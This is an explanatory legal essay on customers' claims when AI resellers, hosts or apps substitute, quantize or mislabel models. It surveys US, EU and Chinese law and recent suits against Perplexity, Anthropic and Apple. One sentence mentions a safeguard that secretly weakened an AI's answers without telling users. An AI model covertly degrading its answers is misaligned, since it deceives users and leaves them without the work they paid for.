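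The hardest part of a claim is proving that the model was switched. In most American civil cases, the customer has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A failed test may not meet that standard, because if few sellers cheat, many failed tests are false alarms.

However, customers only need enough evidence to start a case, such as repeated failures on two different tests. An American court can then order the reseller to hand over its routing records and supplier bills, which would show whether it bought any GPT-5 tokens and how many. A seller that kept no records would be harder to expose, though a court might hold the missing records against it.

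The developer could sue too. If a reseller sells another model's bad answers under OpenAI's name, OpenAI may have a claim under trademark or false-advertising law for the damage to its reputation. It also has more money for a lawsuit than most of the reseller's customers.

### A host that serves a 4-bit copy under the plain name

A customer's claim about reduced precision depends on what the host advertised. If the host advertised 16-bit weights and ran 4-bit ones, it made a false factual claim. If it advertised only "Llama 3.3 70B", the customer has to show that a reasonable buyer would have expected the model to run at its published precision.

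Under the American test, the FTC considers what the targeted group would understand, so a host could argue that developers who know that many hosts quantize might not expect unquantized weights. The customer could reply that the model's name means the published weights. Both arguments are reasonable, and a survey of developers could well decide the matter.

The host could also argue that the difference didn't matter, since some quantized models score almost the same as the originals. The customer would need evidence that buyers care, such as higher prices for 16-bit endpoints or a measured drop in performance on the work they bought the service for. A researcher who needed the exact weights would have a better case than a company that used the model to summarise emails, especially if the researcher had asked about precision before buying.

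An EU consumer could argue that the host's service fell short of what buyers can reasonably expect. To avoid this claim, the host would have to tell consumers specifically about the difference and get their separate agreement to it. If a court considered the difference minor, the consumer might get some money back but couldn't cancel the contract. Most customers of these hosts are businesses, though, and would have to rely on their contracts.

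Evidence is easier to collect when a model's weights are public than in a case about a closed model such as GPT-5. The host's configuration files would show whether it had misdescribed the weights. Poor answers wouldn't prove this, because a faulty chat template can also cause them, but they may still break a promise about quality.

### An app whose terms allow it to change models

An app's sales page can promise a choice of models while its terms reserve the right to change them. For a business customer, such a clause will often permit the change. Consumers have more protection. The FTC warned in its 1983 statement that accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline.

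The FTC took a similar approach to AI in a proposed policy statement of July 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) explains that a company could be deceiving customers if it markets its model as giving the best possible answer but secretly steers it towards another goal. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough. The more the company's choice departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent its notice to them would have to be.

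That reasoning seems to apply to a safeguard that secretly weakens answers, like the one Anthropic briefly used in Fable. But the proposal would create no new legal duties, and FTC (2026) presented it as a response to companies that distort answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives". It doesn't address how the agency would treat a switch made to save money. The FTC isn't known to have adopted a final version.

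In the EU, a consumer contract that lets a company change its service must give a valid reason for the change. The company must also tell customers clearly about the change and can't charge them extra for it. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, customers must get advance notice and can leave without penalty. Protecting a user in distress would probably count as a valid reason, but the company would still have to tell the user about the change. It is less clear whether a temporary switch for one message counts as a change to the service or as a failure to supply what the contract promised.

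If an app's terms allow the company to replace Claude Sonnet with a smaller model, the switch doesn't breach that part of the contract. But if the screen still shows "Claude Sonnet" afterward, the company is making a new false statement, which those terms don't permit. Screenshots and server logs could prove this without anyone having to identify the model from its answers. A company that blames a display bug may still have misled customers, because section 5 doesn't require proof of intent.

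Customers who can prove that the label was false must also show that it mattered. Paying extra for a plan that offers a choice of models would be good evidence. A free user who never chose a model would find this harder to show.

### Buying through a forbidden channel

A relay customer has no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither company owes them the model the relay promised. The customer's claim is against the relay. Breaking Anthropic's terms isn't a crime in itself and doesn't give the relay permission to lie about what it sells, so the customer can still argue that they paid for Claude and got something else.

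A customer's claim is weaker if they knew how the relay got its access. A court may refuse to enforce a contract that depends on stolen cards or false identities, or to help a buyer who knowingly took part. In China, when a contract is invalid, each side normally has to return what it received. The buyer might recover an unused balance but would find it harder to claim the profit they would have made with the genuine model. A very low price would also make it difficult for the buyer to argue that they expected an ordinary, authorised service.

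Customers also face practical obstacles. A developer who brings a claim may have to reveal that they avoided a regional ban, and could lose their other accounts with the AI company. A consumer who bought from an anonymous seller on a Chinese shopping platform can claim against the platform if it can't supply the seller's real name, address and contact details, but a customer who paid a stranger in a chat group doesn't have that option.

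### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act doesn't give customers a general right to know which model answered them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A study app can comply without naming its model.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have more rights. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to give them documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and release date. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Most models released under open licences are exempt, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

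This documentation describes a model, so it doesn't show which model answered a particular request. The duty also falls on the model's developer. A company that buys GPT-5 from a reseller could use OpenAI's documentation to learn what it should be getting, but would still need a contract or a technical check to find out whether it was.

### Lawsuits and regulatory cases so far

The closest lawsuit is a proposed class action against Perplexity, filed in federal court in Northern California on 17 June 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), the complaint alleges that Perplexity sent customers' questions to less capable models without adequate disclosure and sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature on the $20-a-month Pro plan. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports that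 the two users who sued say the cuts came without notice, partway through fixed-term subscriptions.

These are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them. The claim about fixed terms could help the users, because a company that sells a year of service in advance has less freedom to reduce its quality than one whose customers can leave each month. If Perplexity has to hand over its records in the case, they could show how often it switched models.

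*Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), filed three days earlier, doesn't allege model substitution but concerns usage limits, which customers also can't easily check. The suit alleges that the $200 Max plan, advertised as offering 20 times the usage of the $20 Pro plan, delivers only six to eight times as much. If so, Max subscribers would pay 25% to 67% more than Pro subscribers for the same amount of usage. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude* reports that Kahn wants refunds for subscribers and class-action status.

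Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) describes a suit over AI features, including an improved Siri, that Apple had advertised but not yet released. By May 2026, buyers could claim up to $95 each, according to Fortune's *Class Action Lawsuit* page. Their case was easier to prove than one over model substitution, because anyone could see that the features were missing, while a swapped model's answers can look normal.

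The FTC's nearest parallel case is the one against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Fisher Phillips' *Government puts AI companies on notice about boastful advertising* reports that Workado said its model was trained on a wide range of writing, when most of the training material was academic. On other kinds of text, the tool was right only about 53% of the time. The FTC approved a final order in August 2025. Although Workado misdescribed its model rather than replacing it, the case shows that the agency will act on a false claim about what is inside an AI product. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* explains that such actions bind only the companies involved, so the order is only persuasive in cases against others.

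The FTC has been more lenient towards companies whose tools help other people deceive. It withdrew an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the complaint didn't allege that Rytr had deceived anyone itself or knew that its users would (Holland & Knight, 2026). The makers of relay software could use the same argument, but not a reseller that puts a false model name on its own sales page.

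Winning a case doesn't guarantee that customers get their money back. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about earnings, refunds and what its product could do. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment but that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. Collecting from an anonymous relay operator would probably be even harder.

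In Europe, the most relevant decision concerns NOVA AI, a Turkish app that gives access to several companies' chatbots. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed its investigation after the app's operator agreed to explain that the app is a single interface to other chatbots and to describe each of them. The authority did not find that the operator had broken the law, and the case did not involve swapped models.

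The authority's reasoning could still help customers in a substitution case. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that the authority treats the choice of a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the service is free. The authority also rejected the Italian communications regulator's view that the matter fell under the EU's Digital Services Act. If NOVA AI breaks its commitments, the authority can reopen the case and fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. An app that had promised to describe each chatbot accurately would struggle to defend a false model name.
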